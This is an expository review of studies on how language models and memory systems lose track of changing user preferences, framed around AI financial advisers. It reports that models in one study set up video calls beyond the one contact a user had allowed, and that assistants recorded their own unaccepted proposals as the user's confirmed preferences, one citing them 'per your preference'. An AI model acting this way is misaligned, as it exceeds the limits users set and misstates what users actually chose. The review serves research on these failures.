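A model that started again would probably get this right, but this one has its earlier three-hour solution in the conversation and may adjust that instead. It might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, for a total of 4.2 hours. That total is too low because snowballs also melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

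Laban and Hayashi found that in the programming and maths tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so differences between the problems may explain part of the gap. Answers also tended to grow with each attempt, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete request, which suggests that the models were adding to their old answers instead of replacing them.

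An adviser could make the same mistake with the client who mentions a home deposit after the adviser recommends 70% in stocks. If the adviser starts from that first recommendation, it might cut the share only to 60%, although protecting the deposit would mean cutting it to 14%.

The mistake can also be in the adviser's notes. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, distinguish what the user said from what the assistant recorded. In their example, a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant records that it must leave before 6 p.m. That rules out the right flight, so every later suggestion is wrong. When the user rejects a suggestion, the assistant learns that something is wrong but not which of its notes to correct. A client profile has the same weakness, especially if the adviser no longer has the conversation it came from.

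The simulated users in Laban and Hayashi's experiment were unusually helpful, because they always supplied every necessary fact and stayed on topic. Laban and Hayashi therefore expect real conversations to go worse. But a real user might notice a bad answer and restate the whole request, which the simulated users did not do in the main experiment.

### Newer models lose less

All 15 models are now old. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

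Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models on the same kinds of task. When the request was split into pieces, scores out of 100 fell by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5 and 19 for the older GPT-4o. Grok scored highest when it received the whole request at once, but splitting the request lowered its score more than Luna's, so a model's score on complete requests is a poor guide to how well it will handle a conversation.

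The loss was smaller still when models could look things up. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, simulated 1.5 million conversations in which ten models answered factual questions, mostly with the help of a document search. When the question came in pieces, answer quality fell by an average of 11.7% if the system searched with everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% if it searched with only the latest message. An AI adviser that looks up products or interest rates could lose a client's earlier requirements in the same way, before the model begins to write its advice.

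Medical questions are closer to financial advice. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, and reports that GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. The test did not put the same question in two formats, so the score may have dropped because the follow-ups were harder.

### Removing the model's earlier replies

If models go wrong by relying on their own earlier answers, hiding those answers should help. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) kept the user's earlier messages but replaced the models' replies with a short placeholder. This recovered part of the lost performance on Laban and Hayashi's maths problems.

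The study also looked at real conversations between people and chatbots. Another model checked 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote in these conversations and judged that 14% carried over something unsuitable from an earlier reply. The most common problem, with 39 cases, was that GPT-5.2 kept an assumption or format from its earlier reply despite a new instruction from the user.

Huang and colleagues give an example of a user who asked for code to analyse data with one method and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model switched to t-SNE but kept a setting from the old method, which caused an error in the new code.

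To test whether the length of the conversation caused the three most common problems, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. Every case of these problems disappeared, which makes length an unlikely explanation. But the perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can't copy from a reply that is no longer in the conversation, and some of the errors might have disappeared on a second try anyway.

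Li, Li and colleagues tested the second possibility on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. They had it write its final answer again, either from the unchanged conversation or with each of its earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Replacing the replies raised the average score by 36 points more than retrying from the unchanged conversation did, so the model's own earlier replies were causing many of these failures.

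Hiding the earlier replies had a much smaller benefit, about 3 points, across all five models and 2,973 conversations. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, it turned 51% of the 595 failures into successes, but also 15% of the 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most with commands for other software and made results worse on programming tasks.

This makes sense if earlier replies contain useful work as well as mistakes. A client who says "the second plan, but with less in stocks" needs an adviser that still has access to the second plan. Li, Li and colleagues also tried hiding one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, hiding at least one reply improved the result, but the harmful replies were not consistently the oldest or the most recent. An adviser therefore can't avoid the problem just by discarding everything before a certain point.

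### Preferences that form during the conversation

In these experiments, the user has a complete request from the start and merely takes time to state it. *ACCORD* (2026) adds users who don't yet know everything they want or who want something impossible. Its 200 scenarios, half about shopping and half about travel, mix four kinds of preference:

- a firm preference that the user hasn't mentioned, such as a shoe size
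- a preference on which the user is willing to compromise
- a preference that no option can meet, such as a colour that is out of stock, for which the user will accept an alternative
- a preference that the user forms only on learning something new, for instance that one of the flights includes checked luggage.

The last two have equivalents in finance. Many clients want high returns with no risk of loss, and the adviser has to explain that they can't have both and find out which matters more. Other clients may realise they care about quick access to their money only when the adviser mentions a penalty for early withdrawal. Asking about their goals at the start would not reveal that preference, because they don't have it yet.

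The strongest of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. The models did fairly well with preferences the user had simply not mentioned, and worst with impossible preferences and newly formed ones. Instructing them to consider at each step what they were unsure about and whether to ask made little difference.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, investigated why asking questions is sometimes not enough to learn what people want. They had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them about ten features, such as the neckline and the material. Participants could answer immediately or first ask for examples or an explanation. All of them needed help with at least one feature. They could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

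People probably need at least as much help with investments. Few clients can say how large a loss they would accept until they see what it means, for example that a 30% fall would turn $50,000 in stocks into $35,000.

Saracay and colleagues built simulated shoppers who form some preferences only after seeing examples or hearing an explanation. Each of five models could exchange up to five rounds of messages with a shopper before recommending five items. A model succeeded only if its list included the right item and the shopper picked it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it got all the preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them in conversation. No model exceeded 56% for clothes, films or books.

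Some reports left out or misdescribed important features of the items. In other cases, the model stopped gathering information while the shopper still knew too little to recognise the right item. An adviser can likewise settle too early even if it records every answer correctly. The Llama adviser in the laboratory study risked this because it ended its interview once the answers covered a fixed list.

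The simulated shoppers were also easier to help than real ones, because they formed a preference after one suitable message and never changed it.

### Users who correct or replace a requirement

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user takes back something they said. Six models carried out 165 tasks on websites, such as shopping online and looking things up on a map. In one version, the simulated user made a mistaken request and corrected it when the model was about 60% of the way through the task.

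Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six, completed just over half of these tasks after the correction. Without the correction, most models almost never produced what the user really wanted, so the successes show that models can act on a correction partway through a task. It is less clear how many failures the late correction caused, because the models might have failed some of the tasks even with the right request from the start.

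*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on 181 website tasks. Simulated users added requirements, replaced them, or replaced them only if a condition was met, such as accepting overnight flights if daytime ones cost over $150 more. Each model adjusted suitably right after 67% to 69% of the changes, but met every requirement in only 28% to 43% of the tasks.

A suitable first reaction did not always lead to a good result. In one case, a model worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but chose a more expensive one. An adviser could similarly acknowledge a client's plan to buy a home and still recommend a portfolio that puts the deposit at risk.

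The table shows the average share of requirements that each model met when the user added requirements and when the user replaced one outright.

| Model | Browsing tasks, added | Browsing tasks, replaced | Research tasks, added | Research tasks, replaced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 70% | 48% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% | 77% | 57% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 76% | 61% | 65% |
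| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79% | 64% | 40% | 44% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 80% | 74% | 39% | 42% |

All five models did worse with replaced requirements on the simpler browsing tasks but slightly better on the longer research tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the columns, but it gives little support to Laban's expectation, reported in The Decoder, that performance would drop more when users change their minds.

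On 30 of the tasks that only added requirements, Zhang and colleagues also compared giving the model all the requirements at once with giving them gradually. Giving them gradually improved the score in 32% of cases, worsened it in 28% and made no difference in the rest. Laban and Hayashi found much larger losses. Perhaps a model browsing the web relies less on its own earlier words because it also has the current page to work from. An adviser that only chats with its client has no such page, although it could look up the client's account.

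*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reports that, in programming tests, models provided newly requested behaviour at the first attempt in 77.3% of cases but sometimes left earlier requirements unfinished. When a program failed its checks and the model received a report of what was wrong, the model met all the requirements within two more attempts only 15.4% of the time. In 20.9% of the cases where a model did repair an individual fault, another requirement remained unmet.

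For an adviser, this would mean setting aside the home deposit correctly but forgetting the client's earlier request to keep three months' rent in cash. A test that checked only the newest request would miss the mistake.

### Wandering from the original instructions

Models can also overlook what the user first asked for. Laban and Hayashi saw signs of this in their summary task, where each user message supplied new documents. After eight messages, 20% of the models' citations were to documents from the latest message, compared with 8% for the second message and 8% for the third. An even spread would have given each message 12.5%.

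Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of drift more directly in *Drift No More?*. They instructed three open models to write in a formal academic tone, with exactly three bullet points and 100 to 200 words. Over eight rounds, the user then made requests that went against these rules, such as making the text more conversational or adding personal anecdotes.

To measure drift, the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words with those that GPT-4.1 gave:

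D = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

Here q(y) is the probability the tested model gives to a word y, p(y) is the probability GPT-4.1 gives to it, and the sum runs over all possible words. D is zero if the two models give every word the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge.

Drift, D, rose and fell around a fairly steady level rather than growing throughout the conversation. Dongre and colleagues described its change from one round to the next as a + bD, with a and b estimated from the conversations. If b is negative, drift tends towards −a/b. For example, if a is 10 and b is −0.5, that level is 20. Drift of 10 would then grow by 5 in the next round, and drift of 30 would shrink by 5.

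The estimated level for Llama-3.1 8B was 20.4, or 17.6 if the user's goal was repeated. This suggests that drift need not get steadily worse, but the conversations were short and the models are now old. Random variation in the measurements can also make b look negative when nothing is pulling the model back. GPT-4.1 is only a point of comparison, so a model that differs from it may still give a good answer.

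In a second experiment, the models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a goal. They drifted here too. This matters for every study that uses simulated users, because the tested model may seem to fail when the simulated user lost track. Laban and Hayashi checked for such problems by reading 200 of their conversations. Mistakes by the simulation had counted against the tested model in fewer than 2% of them, far too few to explain their results.

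The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as drift. When the user asks for a more conversational text, Dongre and colleagues treat keeping the formal tone as correct. Zhang and colleagues would treat a similar request as a new requirement that the model has to follow. Neither test rewards a model for asking the user whether the new request replaces the earlier instruction.

An adviser would often need to ask whether, and how far, a client's attitude to risk has really changed. Suppose a nervous client with 70% in stocks asks for something a little safer in four messages in a row, and the adviser cuts the share by 15 percentage points each time. Each cut looks reasonable, but together they leave only 10% in stocks, which the client might never have chosen if asked directly. The adviser should ask by the second request, before it cuts the share again.

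## Tests of assistants that remember a user for months

A client who uses an AI adviser for months may mention a new goal in one conversation and ask for a recommendation in a later one. The goal can affect the advice only if the program around the model adds the client's history to the new prompt.

### How an outdated statement survives

Suppose a client says in January that they are comfortable with risk and are saving for retirement. In May they ask for help comparing neighbourhoods because they hope to buy a home in two years. In September they ask how to invest a $5,000 bonus.

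The simplest approach is to put the full history into the September prompt. This loses nothing, but the January statement appears with no sign that anything has changed since. The model has to infer that the May conversation matters for the bonus.

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to search the history and give the model only the passages that resemble the new question. A question about investing resembles the January conversation about risk more than the May conversation about neighbourhoods, so the search may well return the old statement but not the news from May.

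The program can also give the model only written notes on earlier conversations, such as a client profile. If the model that writes the notes doesn't connect the home purchase with the note "comfortable with risk, saving for retirement", it leaves that note unchanged.

Automatic memory updates can still go wrong. *StaleBench* (2026) examined Mem0, a program that extracts notes from conversations and revises them as new ones arrive. When Mem0 ran on a smaller model, an "update" could relabel an old note without changing its text. Another system stored guesses that the user had never stated, such as "the user is likely interested in cycling".

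An outdated note can do a lot of damage once it reaches the model. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), systems passed 75.8% of tests when the retrieved notes contained no harmful outdated information, and 6.0% when they did. If π is the share of cases with such a note, the overall pass rate is:

(1 − π) × 75.8% + π × 6.0%

Mem0 retrieved harmful outdated notes in 27% of cases, and a system called FR-Graphiti did so in 8%. Given pass rates of 75.8% without such notes and 6.0% with them, the predicted overall pass rates are 57% for Mem0 and 70% for FR-Graphiti. This gap of 13 percentage points is close to the 12 points observed. But questions that attract outdated notes may also be harder for other reasons, so the notes may not account for the whole difference between 75.8% and 6.0%.

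None of the three approaches, which give the assistant the full history, written notes or retrieved passages, is clearly best. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them on tasks such as ordering food and booking travel for 56 invented users whose preferences changed over time. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 45.6% of attempts with the full history, 42.7% with notes and 42.4% with retrieved passages. Kimi-K2.6 did slightly better with notes (39.7%) than with the full history (37.8%).

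### Life events that imply a new preference

For HorizonBench, Li and colleagues surveyed real people about their changing preferences. The test covers changes that users imply but don't announce. Its November 2026 version has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Each user's six-month history averages about 4,300 messages, roughly the length of a 400-page book.

Language models generated the histories from a record of each user's preferences. Occasionally, a life event changes two to five of those preferences. The user mentions the event in a conversation but not the new preferences, though later conversations sometimes reveal them. The tested model then chooses which of five replies best suits the user now. If the relevant preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference.

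One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she responds well to comforting replies full of images and stories. A fire at the restaurant and other events that autumn change her preference to step-by-step plans. In December, the day before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The reply that fits her old preference describes a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn, and the correct one gives her three steps for the debate.

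Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main test, at 52.8%. Ten scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Scores could fall that low because Li and colleagues kept only the questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the history, 9.4% of the candidates. When they added questions that only three or four of the five had got wrong, the average score rose by 11.9 points. The scores can therefore be used to compare models, but they don't show how often an assistant misjudges its users in ordinary use.

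If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% of them would be the outdated reply. All 25 models exceeded this share, with a maximum of 37.8%, but the average was only slightly higher, at 29.2%.

The share of errors that were the outdated reply also depends heavily on which model wrote the questions. It was 38.2% on the 981 questions that OpenAI's o3 generated, 25.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash's, which make up more than half of the test. The tested models also did nearly as badly on preferences that had never changed, scoring 27.9% on average, compared with 25.1% on preferences that had changed. The main test alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that models keep using outdated preferences.

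### Forgetting and failing to infer

In a more informative follow-up test, Li and colleagues asked two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, 200 questions about changed preferences and gave them only the relevant conversations. These were the conversations in which the user expressed the old preference, the one in which the user mentioned the life event, and any later ones in which the user expressed the new preference. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user states the new preference outright.

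| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and the change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant messages didn't help, so losing track of the event among thousands of messages was not the cause of the failures. Stating the new preference added 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon, so the models could use a new preference when they were told it. A paraphrase that avoided the words of the new preference helped about as much, which suggests that the models were not merely matching words. In many cases, then, the models had the news but failed to work out what it implied.

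GPT-6 Astra still got half of the questions wrong when the user stated the change, so failing to infer the change doesn't explain all of its errors. Some replies may also express the intended preference unclearly. The same two models agreed with the official label about 82% of the time when they read single replies and named the preference behind each.

Li and colleagues checked whether people could infer these changes. For each of 60 questions, they showed three people the old preference and what the user had said about the event. A majority picked the intended new preference in 52 of them. On the 42 questions where all three did, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 76.2% when given the full history. The people had an easier task, since they knew which preference was in question and didn't have to find the event.

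However, a model that scores well might not be a good adviser. In the human survey, only about one in six planned events was followed by a large shift in related preferences, but 59% of the test's questions involve a changed preference. Training a model to do well on these questions might make it too quick to assume that an event such as a new job has changed a client's preferences. The multiple-choice format also prevents the model from asking the user questions. A clear answer to a clarifying question would supply the same information as the added sentence, so the gains of 11 and 22 points roughly indicate how much asking could help.

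On questions about changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history and 42.2% when it received only the ten messages that best matched the words of the question. That search found the conversation with the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. A message about a diagnosis or a new career rarely shares words with a later question about something else.

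Written notes didn't solve the problem either. With Mem0's notes, GPT-4.1 scored 19.9%, about the same as with the full history. Li and colleagues also had the two newer models write their own notes of up to 400 words from the relevant conversations, and told them to record any changed preference and the reason for it. GPT-6 Astra then scored 21.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 42.0%, both lower than when they read the conversations themselves. A model that misses a changed preference can't record it, and its notes may leave out the event that would have revealed the change later.

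### A cyclist with a broken leg

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that a new fact has made an old one invalid. In its main example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that plans the user's commute should take the injury into account.

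The test has 400 such scenarios, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In half of them, both messages are about the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the new message changes one fact and makes another doubtful, as when the broken leg casts doubt on the cycling. A planned home purchase indirectly affects a retirement portfolio in the same way. The scenarios cover 104 everyday topics, including risk tolerance and investment portfolios.

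Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario. For the cyclist, they were:

- whether the user still commutes by bicycle
- for a maintenance plan, given that the user rides every day
- for a commuting plan for this week.

The models wrote free-form answers, and another model graded them and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall, but its results varied greatly by question.

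| Question | Both messages about the same fact | New fact undermines a different one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Makes an ordinary request that the change affects | 71% | 55% |

Other models did far worse, with GPT-5.4 scoring 15.7% overall and GPT-4o-mini 8.7%. These models are no longer the newest, but *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) still gave 55.2% as the best model's score in September. That paper also found that reliance on outdated memories varies with model size, and it cites earlier work in which larger models were sometimes more easily swayed by conflicting evidence. It would therefore be risky to assume that larger models alone will fix the problem.

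The low scores on questions that assume the old fact is still true are worrying for financial advice, because clients often build assumptions into their requests. Months after mentioning a home purchase, a client might ask, "Since this is all for retirement, which stock fund should I add?" Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually say that an old fact no longer held when asked directly, but it seldom objected when a request assumed the fact still held.

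These questions may be somewhat unfair. Someone who asks for a bicycle maintenance plan after breaking a leg may have recovered, and the request is itself evidence about their current condition. The safest reply would mention the injury and ask whether it has healed. The same applies to the client, who may have given up on the home.

Some scenarios also rely on far-fetched clues. To create the indirect scenarios, Chao and colleagues told a model to write like a mystery novelist who plants innocuous clues. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, which is meant to show that they have moved. Human experts reviewed every scenario, but a client's mention of a home deposit is a much plainer clue than this one.

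LightMem scored highest of the five existing memory systems the researchers tested, at 17.8%, about twice the score of the same small model without it. When a new fact arrived, LightMem found the related old note in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those notes for updating, so the memory kept both the old and new notes. For questions that assumed the old fact was still true, the search usually found the new fact too, but the model still answered wrongly in 99% of those cases. Developers of AI advisers therefore can't assume that new information about a client will affect the advice just because it is in the memory.

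### Suggestions recorded as the user's own preferences

A memory can also be wrong from the start. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that suggested audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The user ignored the suggestion and asked when their passport expired. LangMem, a memory system, still recorded that the user preferred audiobooks read by the author and had chosen one. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four models tested followed the supposed preference without checking, and one told the user its choice was "per your preference".

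The study used 160 scenarios, each with several versions of the same history. In one version the user accepts the assistant's proposal, and in another the user changes the subject. A model got credit only if it acted on the accepted proposal and asked before acting on the ignored one. Across four memory systems and four models, the best combination did both in 23% of these pairs.

Access to the full history didn't help much. With it, the four models succeeded in between 3% and 14% of pairs. Chen and colleagues traced the errors to different stages:

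- With LangMem, the largest share (46%) arose because the notes didn't record whether the user had agreed.
- With another system, A-Mem, 55% arose because the search failed to find the user's response, which was often too short to match the later request.
- With the full history, 71% occurred although the model had the evidence in its prompt.

When two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept a proposal that the user had never accepted, they recorded it as confirmed or as a fact about the user in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the assistant and the model. When a user revised an arrangement, Hermes still kept the old version in 27% to 47% of cases.

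This error could be especially harmful in finance. Suppose an adviser suggests 70% in stocks and the client replies with a question about fees. If the memory records "prefers 70% in stocks", the adviser will treat its own guess as evidence about the client, and its later advice will seem to confirm the guess. The client can't easily correct the record, because they don't remember stating that preference.

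Assistants can also act outside the limits a user set when agreeing to something. In one case, a user accepted the assistant's offer to turn on video "for calls with Leah only". Given the full history, three of the four models also set up a video call with someone else. If a client accepts more risk only for their retirement money, an AI adviser could likewise take more risk with the money for their home deposit.

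Real users seldom accept or reject a proposal outright, which makes this harder. Chen and colleagues examined 395 proposals by assistants in real chatbot conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7% without conditions and ignored 24%. In 41% of cases they simply carried on with the proposed activity, which may show that they agreed to it once but is weak evidence of a lasting preference. An adviser should record who proposed something and what the client said in reply, and ask before treating silence as consent.

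### What clients buy and what suits them

Few of these tests deal with money, but *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests the dangers of memory, lists some financial examples. An assistant may rely on an old financial profile without checking whether it is still accurate, or treat past risk-taking as a fixed trait and recommend more risk than the user can now afford.

*Conv-FinRe*, from February 2026, studies the related danger of learning a client's preferences from their trades. Ten people answered a questionnaire about their finances and attitude to risk. They then made simulated purchases at 23 points over about six weeks, choosing among shares in ten large American companies at real prices from August and September 2025. The researchers turned each person's answers and choices into a conversation with three advisers who favoured different stocks. At each point, seven models ranked the ten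 stocks for the client.

The researchers compared these rankings with the client's actual purchase and with an estimate of what suited the client. For the estimate, they scored every stock as follows:

score = recent return − a × volatility − b × largest recent fall

All three quantities cover the previous seven days and measure how far a stock is from the average of the ten. The numbers a and b measure how much the client dislikes volatility and losses. The researchers chose the values that best explained all of the client's purchases, and treated departures from the scores as noise. They also described the results in words to the participants, who rated the descriptions' accuracy 7.8 out of 9 on average.

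In the table, a fit of 1 means that the model ranked the stocks exactly as these scores do.

| Model | Fit with the estimated preferences | Ranked the client's purchase first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random order | 0.73 | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.94 | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 50% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 0.92 | 54% |

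XuanYuan3, a model trained on financial text, was the best at predicting purchases but among the worst at ranking stocks by the client's estimated preferences. XuanYuan3 and Qwen2.5 matched those preferences less well when given the client's earlier conversations. *Conv-FinRe* calls these two models "behavioral overfitters", meaning that they copied the noise in people's choices. The conversations improved the rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3, and made little difference to the other two models.

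An invented example shows how copying recent trades can lead a model to treat panic as a new preference. Suppose a and b are both 0.2 for a client choosing between two stocks. The volatile stock is one unit above average on all three quantities, so it scores 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. The steady one is one unit below average on all three and scores −0.6. Under the noise that *Conv-FinRe* assumes, the client would usually buy the volatile stock but would buy the steady one 23% of the time. If an alarming headline leads them to buy the steady stock three times in a row, a model that copies recent trades will now classify them as cautious, while one that uses the whole record will change its estimate much less.

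But the same three purchases could come from a client who really has become more cautious. If a and b have risen to 0.6, the steady stock scores 0.2 and the volatile one −0.2, so buying the steady stock is the sensible choice. *Conv-FinRe* can't distinguish these cases because it keeps a and b fixed. A model that correctly detected a lasting change would lose points for it. The test therefore penalises a model for following the latest trades too closely, but not for keeping an outdated view of the client.

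Its measure of what suits a client is also questionable. A week's return is weak evidence of how a stock will serve somebody investing for decades, and the formula favours stocks that have just gone up. Every model's rankings agreed about as closely with a list of recent winners as with the client's estimated preferences. For Llama, the two correlations were 0.73 and 0.74. A model could score well by picking stocks that had recently risen, without understanding the client.

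### Simulated investors after a market shock

*FinPerMA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models update their picture of an investor. It takes each of 276 simulated investors through five to eight events, such as the 2020 crash, trouble in an industry or a change in family life. The investors reveal their preferences indirectly, through trades, questions and worries. The test has 2,994 questions, some of which come right after a severe event to check whether the model has taken it into account.

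Seven models scored between 40.1% and 46.9% with the full history, and between 18.2% and 31.2% without any history. On the multiple-choice questions, which have six options, none scored above about 39%. Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.7-Max with different kinds of memory. It scored 43.6% with the full history, 40.6% with passages retrieved by meaning, and 38.3% with Memobase, a system that writes user profiles. Summaries often kept facts about an investor but lost signs of what the investor wanted, and the advantage of simple retrieval grew after shocks.

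Retrieval did relatively better here than in HorizonBench, where it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about ten points. This may be because an investor's worries about a crash share more words with a later question about investing than a mention of a restaurant fire shares with a request for encouragement.

The correct answers depend on rules that Wang and colleagues wrote themselves. The rules set how strongly each type of investor reacts to each type of event, then multiply the reaction by:

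1 + 0.30 × (N − 0.5) − 0.15 × (E − 0.5)

N is the investor's neuroticism and E their extraversion, both between 0 and 1. The most anxious introvert (N = 1, E = 0) therefore reacts 58% more strongly than the calmest extravert (N = 0, E = 1). Research on investors inspired the rules, but Wang and colleagues state that they did not estimate the rules from real behaviour. The test can show whether a model tracks these simulated investors, but not whether real clients' fears last long enough to justify changing their portfolios.

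*ShiJianBench* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulation on more real data. The researchers adjusted their simulated investors to match the overall behaviour of 7,199 real users of Chinese funds, then compared how each investor fared with and without an AI adviser. Better-written and more personal advice did not always lead to proportionally better results. However, the researchers scored the advisers on investment results, business value and message quality, not on whether the advisers were still using an outdated profile.

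Bakshi and colleagues used two scripted clients to compare a client who corrects a mistaken answer with one who has really changed, but none of these three finance tests makes that comparison.

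## What users tell chatbots, and what rules and services do about outdated answers

In the memory tests, researchers decided what the simulated users revealed and when, but real users decide this for themselves. A chatbot can't consider a goal or a job loss that they never mention.

### How many people ask

Gallup surveyed American adults aged 21 and over in spring 2026. Of those who had looked for financial advice in the past year, 18% had used AI (Revell, 2026, *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools*). Fortune's headline, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026), wrongly applies the rounded figure to all Americans. The share of all adults must be lower, since some had not looked for advice.

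Younger adults are more likely to use AI for financial advice. Morga (2026), in *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance*, reports that among people who sought financial advice, about a quarter of millennials and Generation Z had used AI, compared with 16% of Generation X and 7% of baby boomers. In the US panel described earlier, people under 40 also changed their answers about risk most often, so the people most likely to use chatbots for advice are probably also those whose answers go out of date fastest. Gallup ran the survey with Edward Jones, which sells human financial advice, so the survey is not fully independent.

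Other surveys give much higher figures. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 48% of its American respondents had consulted AI about their finances during the previous three months, whether for advice or just for information. The researchers recruited these people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies, and they may be unusually comfortable with new technology. The 48% would also include people who only looked up basic information, such as what a bond is. Only 15% had used AI for financial advice or information more than once or twice.

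### What people write

Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 people to write three messages to an AI adviser. The first described their finances, with whatever details they thought would help. The second asked how much to spend over the coming year, and the third asked how to divide savings between stocks and safer options. Respondents were told to assume the AI knew nothing else about them. The researchers kept 952 sets of messages after removing those that were probably written by AI or too vague to use.

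The descriptions averaged 43 words. Of these descriptions, 34% gave a dollar amount and 65% contained a number of any kind, which could be just the person's age. The two requests for advice averaged 27 words each. MIT Sloan quotes Choukhmane as saying, "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is."

The researchers searched the messages for words on 27 topics. Income came up in 35% of the descriptions and retirement in 30%. Of the requests for investment advice, 40% used a word connected with attitude to risk. That probably overstates how many people revealed their risk tolerance, because "safer" was both on the word list and in the question, so someone who merely repeated the question would have counted.

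One 25-year-old wrote that they earned about $75,000, paid $1,700 a month in rent and had around $80,000 saved. They wanted to enjoy life more without sacrificing their savings, and asked where to put money now that interest rates were falling. They didn't say what the savings were for, when they might need the money or how large a loss they could stand.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 handled the gaps by giving conditional advice. It recommended an emergency fund, index funds for money the person would not need for at least five years, and savings accounts or government debt for goals one to five years away. This is sensible, and someone planning to buy a home could work out which part applied. But users have to match the advice to their own goals, and they may not realise that a vague plan to buy a home counts as one.

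The experiment gave the model little opportunity to ask for missing details, because it had to answer each request in a single reply of no more than 200 words. In ordinary use, a chatbot might ask a follow-up question, and people might add details after seeing the first answer.

### A lifetime of following the advice

The researchers then simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice every year from age 22 until death, at 90 at the latest. They created 1,000 simulated people, whose pay, employment and investment returns varied from year to year in line with American data. Each simulated year had five steps:

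1. The program took the person's current age, income, job status and savings.
2. It picked a request at random from a survey respondent in a similar position and replaced the figures in it with the simulated person's own.
3. GPT-5.2 replied in words.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, converted the reply into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest.
5. The program drew the year's investment returns and any change in pay or employment, and started again.

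In one such year, the simulated person was 26 and had $24,380, of which $6,442 (26%) was in stocks. The program gave them the 25-year-old's request. The second model interpreted the reply as advice to save $17,845 and put $12,445 of it in stocks. This raised the share in stocks to 45% before the year's returns, without moving any of the money already saved.

The simulation shows what happens when an adviser starts afresh every year with up-to-date figures. It can't show whether an adviser would keep using an outdated profile, because GPT-5.2 had no memory of earlier years. The simulated people had no lasting attitudes either. Each year's request came from a different respondent, so someone might sound bold at 40 and timid at 41.

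Following the advice every year made far more difference than following it once. A third of the real respondents held no stocks, and the average share in stocks was around 30%. Following GPT-5.2's advice once would have raised that average by about 5 percentage points. Following it every year raised the share by as much as 40 points at some ages, to an average of roughly 65%, and the share declined gradually after about age 45. Nearly all of the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, while over a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than that.

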